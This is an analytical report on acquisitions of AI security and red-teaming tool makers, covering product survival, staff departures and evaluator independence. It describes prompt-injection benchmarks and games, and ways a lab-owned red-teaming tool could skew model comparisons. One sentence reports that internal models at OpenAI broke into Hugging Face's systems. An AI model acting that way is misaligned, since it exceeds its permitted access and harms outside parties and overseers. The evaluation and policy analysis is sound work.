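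Gandalf is free to play, and Lakera learns from players' successful attacks which tricks its guardrail needs to catch. Check Point has the same reason to keep the game open. This fits the pattern at Protect AI, where the free things that helped improve a paid product did better than those that competed with one. However, Gandalf runs on Lakera's servers, so players would have no copy to use if Check Point closed it.

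In October 2025, the month after Check Point announced the deal, Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used players' attacks to build a public benchmark called b3. It measures how well the language model at the core of an agent resists attack. Testing a complete agent is slow, and the result depends on many things besides the model. The benchmark therefore takes ten situations in which an agent might be attacked and recreates only the moment when the model reads the malicious text, so that any model can be tested under the same conditions.

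They ran 31 models through the benchmark. Models that reasoned before answering tended to resist attacks better, while larger models were no safer than smaller ones. A company choosing a model for an agent could use both findings without buying anything from Lakera. b3 ranked models from several AI labs and, as with Cisco's test of R1, no lab being tested owned the company testing it. b3 also drew attention to a danger that Lakera sells protection against, but the government institute's involvement makes the results somewhat more credible than a vendor's own test would be.

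The research for b3 must have been well under way before the sale, so the benchmark is weak evidence of what Check Point will fund. A second benchmark of the same quality, begun after the sale, would be much stronger evidence.

### Do more people get the tools?

Security companies argue, plausibly, that a startup's product reaches more people once a large company sells it. A startup has to win over each customer's security department from scratch, while Check Point says it already protects more than 100,000 organisations and Palo Alto Networks has nearly 70,000 network security customers. Those customers have already approved the supplier, signed a contract and trained their staff on its software, so adding another product is fairly easy.

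Arora goes further and says a platform protects customers better than a collection of separate tools, because attacks now move too fast for people to piece together warnings from different suppliers. PwC's Harshul Joshi made a similar point in Swanson's announcement, though PwC has an alliance with Palo Alto Networks and advises companies on installing its products. Arora can show that customers like the arrangement, since those who have committed to the company's platforms spend over 20% more each year than the year before. Investors can learn a good deal about revenue from that figure, but it doesn't measure whether customers are safer.

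Prisma AIRS offers the best test of the claim about reach, because Palo Alto Networks reports how it sells.

| | Reported on 1 September 2026 | Reported on 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisma AIRS customers | Over 800 | Over 1,000 |
| Yearly recurring revenue from Prisma AIRS | Over $100 million | Nearly $170 million |
| Average per customer | About $125,000 | About $170,000 |

This is fast growth, and Arora calls Prisma AIRS the fastest-growing product in the company's history. More large businesses very likely pay for some descendant of Protect AI's tools now than did when the startup sold them itself. But after more than a year, Prisma AIRS had 1,000 customers, only about 1.4% of the 70,000 network security customers the company could sell it to.

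The figures don't measure how much Protect AI's products contributed to the growth. Palo Alto Networks launched Prisma AIRS in April 2025, on the same day it announced the deal. The platform also controls agents' identities, monitors their behaviour and filters their traffic, so some customers may never have scanned a model file or run a red-team test. A fair comparison would also need the number of customers Protect AI had before the sale.

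A few very large contracts, including one worth several million dollars with a payments company, raise the average payment, so a typical customer pays less than $170,000. Even so, Prisma AIRS is a product for large organisations. The small teams that used LLM Guard for free are unlikely to become customers just because the free program has stopped.

Nobody knows how many such teams there were. About 3,200 people had marked LLM Guard as a favourite on GitHub, and 468 had copied its code there, but many of them may never have used it in a product, and others could have installed it without doing either. Comparing 3,200 with 1,000 therefore doesn't show that the sale reduced the number of protected companies. The sale seems to have widened access for businesses that buy from Palo Alto Networks and narrowed it for developers who relied on the free guardrail.

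Large security companies can also spread free tools, as Cisco did with ClamAV. People who scan files with ClamAV get the check on AI models without having to look for a new program or know they need one. Protect AI did something similar before its sale, when Hugging Face began using Guardian to scan the public's files. Both checks reached people because they came free with something those people already used. A security company can arrange this as easily as a startup if it wants to.

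### CrowdStrike's plans for Fiddler and Dreadnode

CrowdStrike intends to move faster than the other buyers. It expects to put Fiddler's and Dreadnode's products on general sale in the same quarter it completes the purchases, according to Otto. Palo Alto Networks finished integrating Protect AI about three months after the purchase closed.

As Falcon Observe, Fiddler will have to suit both developers and the security departments that buy Falcon. It currently works with several common tools for building agents, including LangGraph, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Development Kit, and those connections need regular updates as the tools change. Security departments may care more about audit records and alerts. If CrowdStrike prioritizes those features, the product could survive but no longer help developers much with finding faults.

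Dreadnode gives away Crucible, a website of challenges in which people practise attacking AI systems, and Rigging, an open-source library for building programs around language models. In 2025 its researchers turned 70 of the Crucible challenges into AIRTBench, which tests whether a language model can carry out such attacks by itself. Developers can keep their copies of Rigging whatever CrowdStrike decides. Crucible, like Gandalf, works only while someone runs its servers, and CrowdStrike will take over that job once the deal closes.

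## How often do products and teams survive a technology acquisition?

The AI deals are too few and too recent to show how long a product usually lasts after a sale. Economists who tracked hundreds of earlier purchases by large technology companies found that most of the startups' products disappeared within a few years. Studies also found that acquired workers leave much faster than ordinary new hires.

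### What happened to the products

Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought 175 companies between 2015 and 2017. *Mergers in the digital economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) found that by September 2019 the buyers had discontinued 60% of the products, mostly within a year of the purchase, and still offered 27% as before. The fate of the other 13% was unclear. Buyers were about 20 percentage points more likely to discontinue a product in their most important line of business. Each extra year of the startup's age lowered the risk by about one point.

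A product counted as discontinued if the buyer no longer supplied, maintained or updated it under its original name, even if the buyer renamed it and kept selling it. By this definition, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point have discontinued the main products of Robust Intelligence, Protect AI and Lakera, although customers can still buy the software.

*Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025) distinguishes renamed products from closed ones, using categories from Gautier and Maitry (2024). A product is "continued" if it keeps its name and its own website, and "integrated" if the buyer still offers it without a separate website. For example, Microsoft bought Peer5, whose software reduced the bandwidth large video streams need, and made the software part of a Microsoft service. Any other product counts as closed, whether or not the buyer announced it. Of the five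 main AI cases, only Humanloop's product counts as closed by this definition, compared with four by the older definition.

Most of the acquired products did not last, even counting renamed products as survivors. Bottan and Gautier followed 327 purchases that the same five companies made from 2015 to 2021. By January 2025, 19% of the products continued, 12% were part of something larger and 61% were gone, mostly without an announcement. They could not trace the rest. Microsoft kept 44% of its acquired products in some form, while Apple kept only 8%. Microsoft's figure may overstate how often business software survives, because it includes game studios, which have good reason to keep names that players know.

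AI products did worse. Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, found that 46 of the 56 AI companies (82%) the five giants bought in those years no longer offered a product. The gap between 82% and 61% is somewhat overstated, because the lower figure counts untraceable products as surviving. Excluding them raises it to 67%. Bottan and Gautier think the buyers of AI companies may have cared more about the technology than the product, but allow that AI companies may simply have failed more often.

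*Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions* (Affeldt and Kesler, 2021) found that half of the 54 mobile apps the five companies bought from 2015 to 2019 later closed. The researchers inferred most closures from an app's absence from Google's Play Store. That is a reasonable test for a company that is mainly an app, but a poor one for a company like Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon bought.

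The surviving apps tended to become free but requested more access to users' personal data. Competing apps' chance of releasing an update in a given quarter fell by 2.8 percentage points after a purchase, from roughly 70%, and developers launched fewer new apps in those markets. Affeldt and Kesler do not claim that the purchases caused these declines. If the purchases were the cause, a customer looking for a replacement could find that the alternatives were improving more slowly.

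SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, used the simplest measure of survival, which is whether an acquired company still has a website. *Big Tech acquires a new company every 11 days* reports that 67% of 191 acquired companies had lost theirs. SOMO warned that this did not prove the buyers had discontinued the products.

| Study | Purchases | What counted as discontinued | Share discontinued |
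|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and Lamesch | 175 companies, 2015–2017 | No longer offered or maintained under the original name | 60% |
| Affeldt and Kesler | 54 apps, 2015–2019 | App withdrawn | Half |
| Bottan and Gautier, April 2025 | 327 companies, 2015–2021 | No longer offered under any name | 61% |
| Bottan and Gautier, December 2025 | 56 AI companies, 2015–2021 | No longer offered under any name | 82% |
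| SOMO | 191 companies | Website closed, closing or redirecting to the buyer | 67% |

These studies cover many of the same purchases by the same few buyers, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

### Removing a rival or hiring a team

A buyer may close an acquired product because it competes with one of the buyer's own. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) gave such deals their name and looks for them among drug companies. One example is Questcor, which had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug that treats spasms in infants. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a potential competitor, and did not develop it.

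A company that already sells a similar drug gains less from finishing a new one than a startup would, because the new drug would take some sales from its existing one. The company may even be willing to buy the startup just to stop the work.

Cunningham and her co-authors tested this on more than 16,000 drug projects. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer had a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue after the purchase than projects bought by companies without a similar drug. The effect was concentrated in markets with little competition. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were killer acquisitions.

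They also found that only 22% of the startups' inventors ended up working for the buyer, and that those who did became no more productive, so a wish to hire the scientists does not explain the closures. Most of Humanloop's team, by contrast, moved to Anthropic, which had no similar product to protect.

It is harder to tell why a buyer closed a product in technology than in pharmaceuticals, where researchers can follow a project through clinical trials. Bottan and Gautier suggest treating a closure as suspicious if it comes soon after the purchase and the buyer already has a similar product. Of the 36 announced closures they had enough information to check, nine came in the year of the purchase or the next and involved a buyer with a similar product. Those nine are under 3% of the 327 purchases, but the check leaves out 156 products that disappeared without an announcement.

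Even a closure that meets both conditions can be innocent. Apple bought Fleetsmith, which helped companies manage their Apple devices, and closed it two years later. It suggested that customers move to other services, including a comparable one of its own. Apple may have been removing a competitor, or it may have put Fleetsmith's technology into its own service and no longer needed both.

There is some evidence that a startup's technology outlives its product. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) studied 1,190 purchases by eight technology companies, including Cisco. After a purchase, other inventors cited the startup's patents more often than comparable ones, and only part of the increase came from the buyer's own citations. But most of the startups had no patents, so this result is little evidence about software such as guardrails.

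A buyer can also hire a team mainly to keep it away from a competitor, a motive that *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) calls talent hoarding. If a company buys a patent that a rival could use more profitably, it can license the patent to the rival, and both gain. It cannot do the same with employees, because it does not own them. Customers would struggle to tell hoarding from ordinary hiring, since the buyer closes the product either way.

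Removing a rival looks like the least common motive for buying AI safety tools. The incentive is weaker in a crowded market, and most of the security companies were buying something they lacked. OpenAI closed its own evaluation service and sent customers to Promptfoo, which is the reverse of a killer acquisition. LLM Guard is the closest match to a killer acquisition, because it overlapped with a product that Palo Alto Networks sells. By the same reasoning, Virtue AI's guardrails are at more risk than its testing tools, because its buyer, Fortinet, already had a guardrail.

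### How fast the staff leave

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US census records to follow 230,000 workers at 3,700 young high-tech companies that were bought between 1990 and 2011. He compared them with regular hires of similar age, pay and gender who joined the same buyers in the same year. In the first year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. At those rates, a startup with 20 employees besides its founders would lose about seven of them in the first year instead of two or three. The gap narrowed over the next two years.

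Kim attributes acquired workers' faster departures to their not having chosen their new employer, as ordinary hires had. Acquired workers left even faster when the startup had a more entrepreneurial culture than the buyer, but ordinary hires did not. High earners were especially likely to leave.

The 34% figure probably understates the early losses. Kim left out the roughly 10% of acquired workers who stayed at the buyer for less than two quarters, and counting them would raise it to about 40%. He could not tell resignations from dismissals, although leavers from both groups were about equally likely to become unemployed. The main results also exclude founders.

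More recent data suggest that over half the team is gone after three years. Ederer and colleagues traced staff from 487 startups through online career profiles. They report an average loss of more than 60% in their abstract, but in their introduction they report that 45% of staff remained, a loss of 55%.

AI specialists are well paid and have many other offers, so Kim's results suggest that they would leave faster than most. But the engineers who went from Humanloop to Anthropic may stay longer, because each accepted a new job and so had more say than employees whose whole company is bought. Such a group may still be split up. *Acqui-hires* (2023) found that buyers kept teams together when the teams' know-how was disruptive and otherwise dispersed them.

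*Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), the published version of his research, found a smaller gap between acquired workers and ordinary hires when the founders stayed, when staff had been at the startup longer, and when the buyer ran it as a separate unit. Robust Intelligence and Protect AI kept their chief executives but did not stay separate, and Virtue AI had already lost three founders when Fortinet bought it.

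*Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (Kim, 2020) found that being acquired substantially raised the rate at which employees left to start companies, perhaps because a new owner gives their ideas less priority. The people who built an acquired tool may therefore go on to build its replacement.

### Open-source projects after a sale

Popular open-source projects can lose their main developers even without a sale. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that the core developers of 315, or 16%, had abandoned them. New developers took over 128 of those, or about 41%. The rate may be lower for security tools such as LLM Guard, which need more upkeep than most projects.

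A sale adds to the risk that a project will stall. ECGI's *When takeovers meet GitHub users productivity takes a hit* reports that GitHub activity by employees of target companies fell 14% after a takeover announcement and stayed lower for months. The quality of their code also seemed to fall. LLM Guard's releases ended soon after the announcement of Protect AI's sale, which fits this pattern, though a single project could have stalled for many reasons.

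Employees also move to the new owner's projects. Research by Wei Chen found that after an acquisition, the acquired company's staff contributed less to its open-source projects and more to the buyer's, while outside developers contributed more (Eller College of Management, *Research Examines How Acquisitions Impact Open Source Software Contributions*, 2021). The total number of code changes to a project such as Promptfoo could therefore stay steady while its paid team shrinks, so counting the changes made by employees would be a better check on the team.

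### What to expect before knowing the details

None of the product studies covers acquisitions by AI labs or security companies. Apart from Promptfoo, the labs' record so far looks closer to that of the technology giants. Products bought by security companies will probably survive more often than the averages in those studies.

It is too early to be sure how these acquisitions will turn out. Bottan and Gautier left out AI acquisitions less than four years old because their outcomes were not yet settled, and even Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence was only in August 2024. The risk of closure does seem to fall with time. Most of the closures that Gautier and Lamesch found came within a year of the purchase. Bottan and Gautier rechecked 89 products that were still available in January 2024 and found that few had closed in the following year.

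A customer who knows only that a large technology company has bought the maker of an AI tool should expect the tool to be gone in about four years. Based on past acquisitions, the chance that it survives in any form is about one in three if all products are counted, and less than one in five if only AI products are. A surviving product may well have a new name, and fewer than half of the people who built it are likely to still be at the company. Closures tend to come early, so the customer has good reason to export its test cases and logs in the first few weeks after the acquisition.

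## Can a safety tool be trusted when an AI lab or a security company owns it?

A company can reasonably use a lab-owned tool to test its own products if it checks the parts of the tool that could favour the lab. It should not treat the results as independent evidence that the lab's models are safe. Security companies have less reason to prefer one lab's model to another's, but they sell more when AI looks dangerous.

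### A bank compares two models

Suppose a bank is choosing between a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic for an assistant that answers customers' questions about loans and savings. It attacks each model 1,000 times with Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns, and counts the failures. The comparison could favour OpenAI's model even if nobody at OpenAI falsified anything.

Choosing which attacks to run could be enough to favor one model. Imagine that OpenAI's model gives in to 2% of attacks hidden in documents and 6% of attacks that a user types, and that Anthropic's model has the opposite weaknesses. If the bank runs 500 of each, both models fail 40 times. If it runs 800 hidden attacks and 200 typed ones, OpenAI's model fails 28 times and Anthropic's 52. Every attack is genuine, but changing the mix turns a tie into a clear win for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026)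 concedes that a lab's own claims have the same limit, since calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

The mix of attacks could also become unfair by accident. OpenAI's engineers can try Promptfoo's newest attacks on their own models before anyone else sees the attacks, while Anthropic's engineers have to wait until they are public. OpenAI's models could then do better on the tests because its engineers have already dealt with those attacks.

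Open code removes much of this worry, because the bank's security team can read the tests, count how many there are of each kind and change the proportions to suit its own risks. For example, it could run very few of the hidden attacks if the bank's assistant never opens customers' documents. But unless the bank pays for the On-Premise version, Promptfoo's servers generate the tests for bias and bad financial advice, which are probably the ones a bank needs most. The bank can read those tests, but it can't see how the servers chose them.

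The grading model may also favour its own lab's style. Suppose each candidate gives 50 harmful answers, and an OpenAI grader spots 90% of Anthropic's and 70% of OpenAI's. The bank would count 45 failures for Anthropic's model and 35 for OpenAI's. To check for this bias, the bank could try a second grader and have two employees mark a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Giving the tool's owner extra time to fix flaws would be harder to notice. Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to the product's maker and wait for a fix before publishing it. Suppose Promptfoo's staff found an attack that worked on both companies' models, and told OpenAI three months before adding it to the tool but Anthropic only two weeks before. The attack could then enter the tool when only Anthropic's model was still vulnerable. Reading the code would not reveal the unequal treatment,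 because the attack would not be in it during the wait. Publishing a single deadline for all labs would remove the problem. Without one, the bank's best protection is a second tool with a different owner.

Ownership might also let OpenAI see where its rivals are weak. OpenAI can study Anthropic's public models without any customer's help, but the bank's records would show which weaknesses worry the bank and which supplier it is leaning towards, and OpenAI's salespeople could use that information. Promptfoo keeps results on the bank's machine unless somebody shares them. The bank can also run the tool inside its own network and ask for a contract that forbids Promptfoo from passing its records to OpenAI.

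Defenders of lab ownership can fairly argue that OpenAI wants to find its own faults, because it is building Promptfoo into its agent platform and a customer whose agent leaks data will blame OpenAI regardless of the test results. That is a good reason to expect thorough attacks on OpenAI's models, but a weaker reason to expect fair comparisons with other models. OpenAI could find all its faults in private and still ship default settings that make its models look better than they are.

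Reproducible tests have a similar limit. If the bank saves the attacks, the answers, the version number and the grader's settings, another team can repeat the comparison and would soon expose an invented result. Repeating it would not expose a lopsided selection of attacks, because the same attacks would give the same result.

### Measuring the effect of an owner

One possible source of bias in a safety tool is the language model it uses as a grader. In published experiments, models acting as graders have rated their own answers above others that people judged equally good. An independent tool with the same grader would have the same bias, so these experiments do not show how a change of owner affects a tool.

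The labs' tests of each other's models offer slightly more relevant evidence. Foxxe Labs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge* reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged models in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini matched or beat Anthropic's own models on tests of whether a model behaves as intended. A lab can evidently produce a comparison that does not favour it. But the exchange was a public display of cooperation, and each lab knew that the other was testing it too, so it is a poor guide to the default settings of a product that one lab sells to the other's customers.

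A direct test would compare the same tool before and after its sale. A researcher could run the last version of Promptfoo from before March 2026 and a current version on the same day, against the same models. The graders would not know which model had written each answer. Suppose the old version made both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fail 10% of the time, while the new one made OpenAI's fail 12% and Anthropic's 18%. The increase would be six percentage points larger for Anthropic's models. With 1,000 attacks per model and version, chance alone could produce a gap of about four points, so a gap of six would need another explanation.

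Ownership would be only one possible explanation, since attack methods might have improved in a way that happened to suit Anthropic's models. The researcher should therefore run the same comparison on old and new versions of a tool that had not been sold. If a similar gap appeared there, the sale would probably not be the cause.

Most of this experiment is feasible today, because anyone may still run the old versions under their open-source licence. The exception is the tests generated on Promptfoo's servers. Outsiders cannot restore those servers to their earlier state, so the experiment would miss the part of the tool that is hardest to inspect.

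### Security companies gain from alarming results

Check Point does not train leading AI models, so the bank could worry less about favouritism if it used Check Point's red-teaming tool to choose between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's. But Check Point has a financial stake in how often models fail overall, because it also sells the guardrail that stops the failures.

Harsher tests would serve that interest without changing the models' ranking. If two models had failure rates of 4% and 6% in fair tests, they might have rates of 8% and 12% under unusually severe attacks. The bank would still choose the better model, but it might buy protection it did not need. Broad definitions of an issue can also produce large numbers, as with the 352,000 issues Protect AI flagged in model files.

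A strict grader would have a similar effect by counting mildly careless answers as dangerous. The bank can detect this by grading a sample of the answers itself and by sending harmless requests to see how many the guardrail blocks. It can also exclude attacks that the model resists on its own when evaluating the guardrail, as Dropbox did.

A security company has an incentive to publish newly discovered flaws early because they are good advertising, which risks making them public before the lab has fixed them. Knowing customers' weaknesses also helps a security company sell its products. CrowdStrike's plan to base product recommendations on Dreadnode's findings could save customers time, but CrowdStrike would be selling fixes for problems it had identified itself.

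Ties to particular labs can bring favouritism back. Check Point's agent product and Fiddler both need working connections to Google's products, and Google trains its own models. Cisco's investment arm joined a funding round for Anthropic in March 2025. If Cisco still holds those shares, it has a direct interest in how well Anthropic's models do in Cisco's tests.

Cisco's best-known test, which came before that investment, reported failures by American labs' models as well as DeepSeek's. That counts in Cisco's favour, but a customer would still want to know whether it would publish an equally bad result about Anthropic now.

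### When other people have to rely on the result

The bank tests for its own benefit, and can inspect the tests and change the settings. People who read a third-party evaluator's report usually can't do either. The evaluator may have seen confidential information that the lab will not publish, so regulators, insurers and the public have to take its conclusions largely on trust. This is why evaluators are formally required to be independent.

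*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information. They must also be free from commercial or political influence, which rules out a lab's internal audit department even if it operates separately from the product teams.

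Individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the company they assess, and their firm should not depend on one client for a material share of its revenue. Other professions have capped one client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, though Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because it has so few leading developers. Auditing has to stay strictly separate from consulting. Auditors should also be able to choose their own measures and criteria, which addresses the bank's problem of a test mix that somebody else selected.

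*Frontier AI Auditing* describes AEF-1 as the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 requires that the "system provider", the company whose system is being tested, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It also requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts in each evaluation.

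In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the lab's criteria for evaluators. They need expertise in assessing advanced models, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong. They should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has the strictest wording. It concerns embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant commercial business with such companies, and that keep full editorial control of their reports. They also want funding to continue even if the findings embarrass the lab.

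Ownership is only part of what makes an evaluation independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, including who defines the harms and the scoring, who controls the computing power and whether evaluators can publish and repeat their work. Evaluators that no lab owns can still have limited access. Two such non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating how internal models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but could not query the model involved (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

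### Promptfoo, security companies and Faculty under these rules

The table applies the four sets of rules to evaluators with different owners. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the consulting firm's evaluation of Anthropic.

| Rule | Promptfoo assessing OpenAI | Promptfoo assessing Anthropic | A security company assessing a lab | Faculty assessing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
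| AEF-1: the assessed company does not control the evaluator | Fails | Passes, but must disclose its owner | Passes | Passes, on what is public |
| Anthropic: no equity in the assessed company and no dependence on it | Fails | Passes | Passes if it holds no shares in the lab and does not depend on it | Accenture probably passes; Faculty is unclear |
| Open letter: no lab as owner, no other significant business with labs | Fails | Fails | Depends on its partnerships | Appears to fail |
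| *Frontier AI Auditing*: free from commercial influence, auditing separate from consulting | Fails | Fails | Possible, if product sales stay separate | Depends on separation inside Accenture |

Promptfoo cannot be an independent evaluator of OpenAI under any of these rules. OpenAI can still use it for internal tests, and an outside auditor could run it too if the auditor chose the attacks and checked the grading.

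Security companies are in a better position. Brundage and colleagues list penetration-testing firms, which break into clients' systems with permission, among the possible auditors. A company such as Palo Alto Networks would still have to stop its auditors from recommending its own guardrails. It would also need to examine its dealings with any lab it audits, because reselling the lab's models or sharing customers with it could count as other significant business.

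Faculty, which Accenture owns, is the hardest case. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty's work will include red teaming models, testing safeguards and assessing alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture a full $1 billion over that period, about $200 million a year, it would be well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. Faculty is much smaller, so the same money could make up a large share of its income.

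Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger obstacle. In December 2025 the two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). If Faculty reported a serious fault in Claude, Accenture's consultants would have to explain it to the clients they were selling Claude to. Accenture could put a strict barrier between Faculty and those consultants, as accounting firms do between auditors and consultants. That might meet the requirements in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but the open letter's condition has no exception for barriers.

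In addition to relying on Faculty, Anthropic has given a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its own results. Readers can give Faculty's findings more weight where METR, which has no comparable consulting business, reaches similar conclusions.

### Control by a competitor

Promptfoo passes AEF-1's control rule when it assesses Anthropic, even though OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, owns it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) calls this a loophole. Under the rule, OpenAI and Anthropic could each control the company that evaluates the other, as long as each evaluator disclosed the competitor's stake.

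Medicine has a stricter practice. Bak-Coleman notes that when two American heart associations write treatment guidelines, they treat an expert's tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant. The expert can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

Goodfire is a current example in AI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named it as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Anthropic may no longer hold the shares.

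An evaluator owned by a lab's competitor would have a motive to look hard for the lab's faults, and perhaps to exaggerate them. With embedded access, it could also learn the lab's secrets. Two labs controlling each other's evaluators is more worrying for the public, because both labs would gain if neither evaluator looked too closely.

The forum had partly answered this objection before Bak-Coleman made it. Its September letter excludes embedded evaluators that any frontier AI company, including a competitor, owns or governs. But the letter is not part of AEF-1, and a minority investment such as Anthropic's in Goodfire would usually not amount to ownership or governance. Bak-Coleman published the objection on 3 December 2026, so the forum has had little time to reply directly.

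A ban on every tie to a competitor would exclude many of the available experts, including Transluce, which chairs the forum. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as donations from their personal holdings, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It took nothing from the labs themselves and gives donors no editorial control, but it is now assessing one of the two labs.

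An earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that good intentions are not enough, because the public has to be able to trust the arrangement. It uses METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. People will answer differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered all four of OpenAI's assessors credible but complained that they had less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

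Bak-Coleman found another gap in AEF-1. Its checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff work for the assessed company or its direct competitors at the time, but none about job offers. During METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR could still truthfully answer no, although it disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report. A startup's founders could likewise negotiate an acqui-hire with a lab while evaluating its models and still answer no. The lab would not control them yet, but they would have a strong personal reason to please it.

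### What Scale AI's customers did

Some customers have reacted much more sharply to a supplier's loss of neutrality than AEF-1 would require. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplied labs with human-labelled training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days the press reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale. Scale said that it remained independent and would protect customers' data.

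The reaction had other causes. OpenAI said it had begun to reduce its work with Scale before the deal, and several competitors offered similar services. Scale also provided data labelling rather than tests. Customers' instructions to its human labellers revealed what they wanted their next models to learn, so customers had more reason to fear leaks than biased results.

Still, Google did not wait for evidence that Meta had seen anything. Meta's minority stake was enough to make Google act, whereas AEF-1 focuses on control. Rival labs apparently judged that they could not verify Scale's promises and that switching would do them less harm than wrongly trusting Scale.

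The bank in the earlier example would probably be slower to leave Promptfoo than teams at Anthropic and Google, which had adopted the tool before the sale. The bank does not compete with OpenAI, and it can keep its results on its own machines. The Anthropic and Google teams have much more to lose by staying. They are also the users best placed to notice if Promptfoo's support for their models gets worse, so if they left, the tool would lose one of the better outside checks on its neutrality.

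### The demand for outside auditors

Governments are now creating demand for independent testing, which a lab-owned tester cannot meet. In September 2026 Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators. In December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Desai (2026), in a *Schellman CEO* article whose headline refers to the Accord's "giant loophole", asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation.

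Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Starting in 2028, these audits will check whether developers meet the law's requirements, including publishing a framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor might consider Promptfoo's results as part of the evidence, but OpenAI could not plausibly hire Promptfoo as the independent third party, because it owns the company.

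Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models. Deciding who qualifies has taken further work, including a workshop that the EU's AI Office described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

In Illinois, as under the Accord, the company still hires its own auditor. Safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they chose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Even an assessor that no lab owns has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again.

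Economists have measured this effect in another industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

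There are similar proposals for AI. One in Tech Policy Press suggests that labs pool their money in a common assessment fund. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026. When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture itself, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, September 2026).

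## What can keep a tool available and independent after a sale?

Most safeguards work only if someone arranges them before a buyer appears. Customers can negotiate a long shutdown notice and keep their own copies of their data, and founders can give up some control over the code. Once talks begin, founders usually have to keep them secret, so customers learn of the sale too late to ask for safeguards. Governments can examine a deal later, but they look for harm to competition, and a useful tool can be shut down without harming competition.

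### Contract terms

Customers have to get these terms when they sign or renew. Large businesses can often get them, but small teams that accept the standard terms online usually can't.

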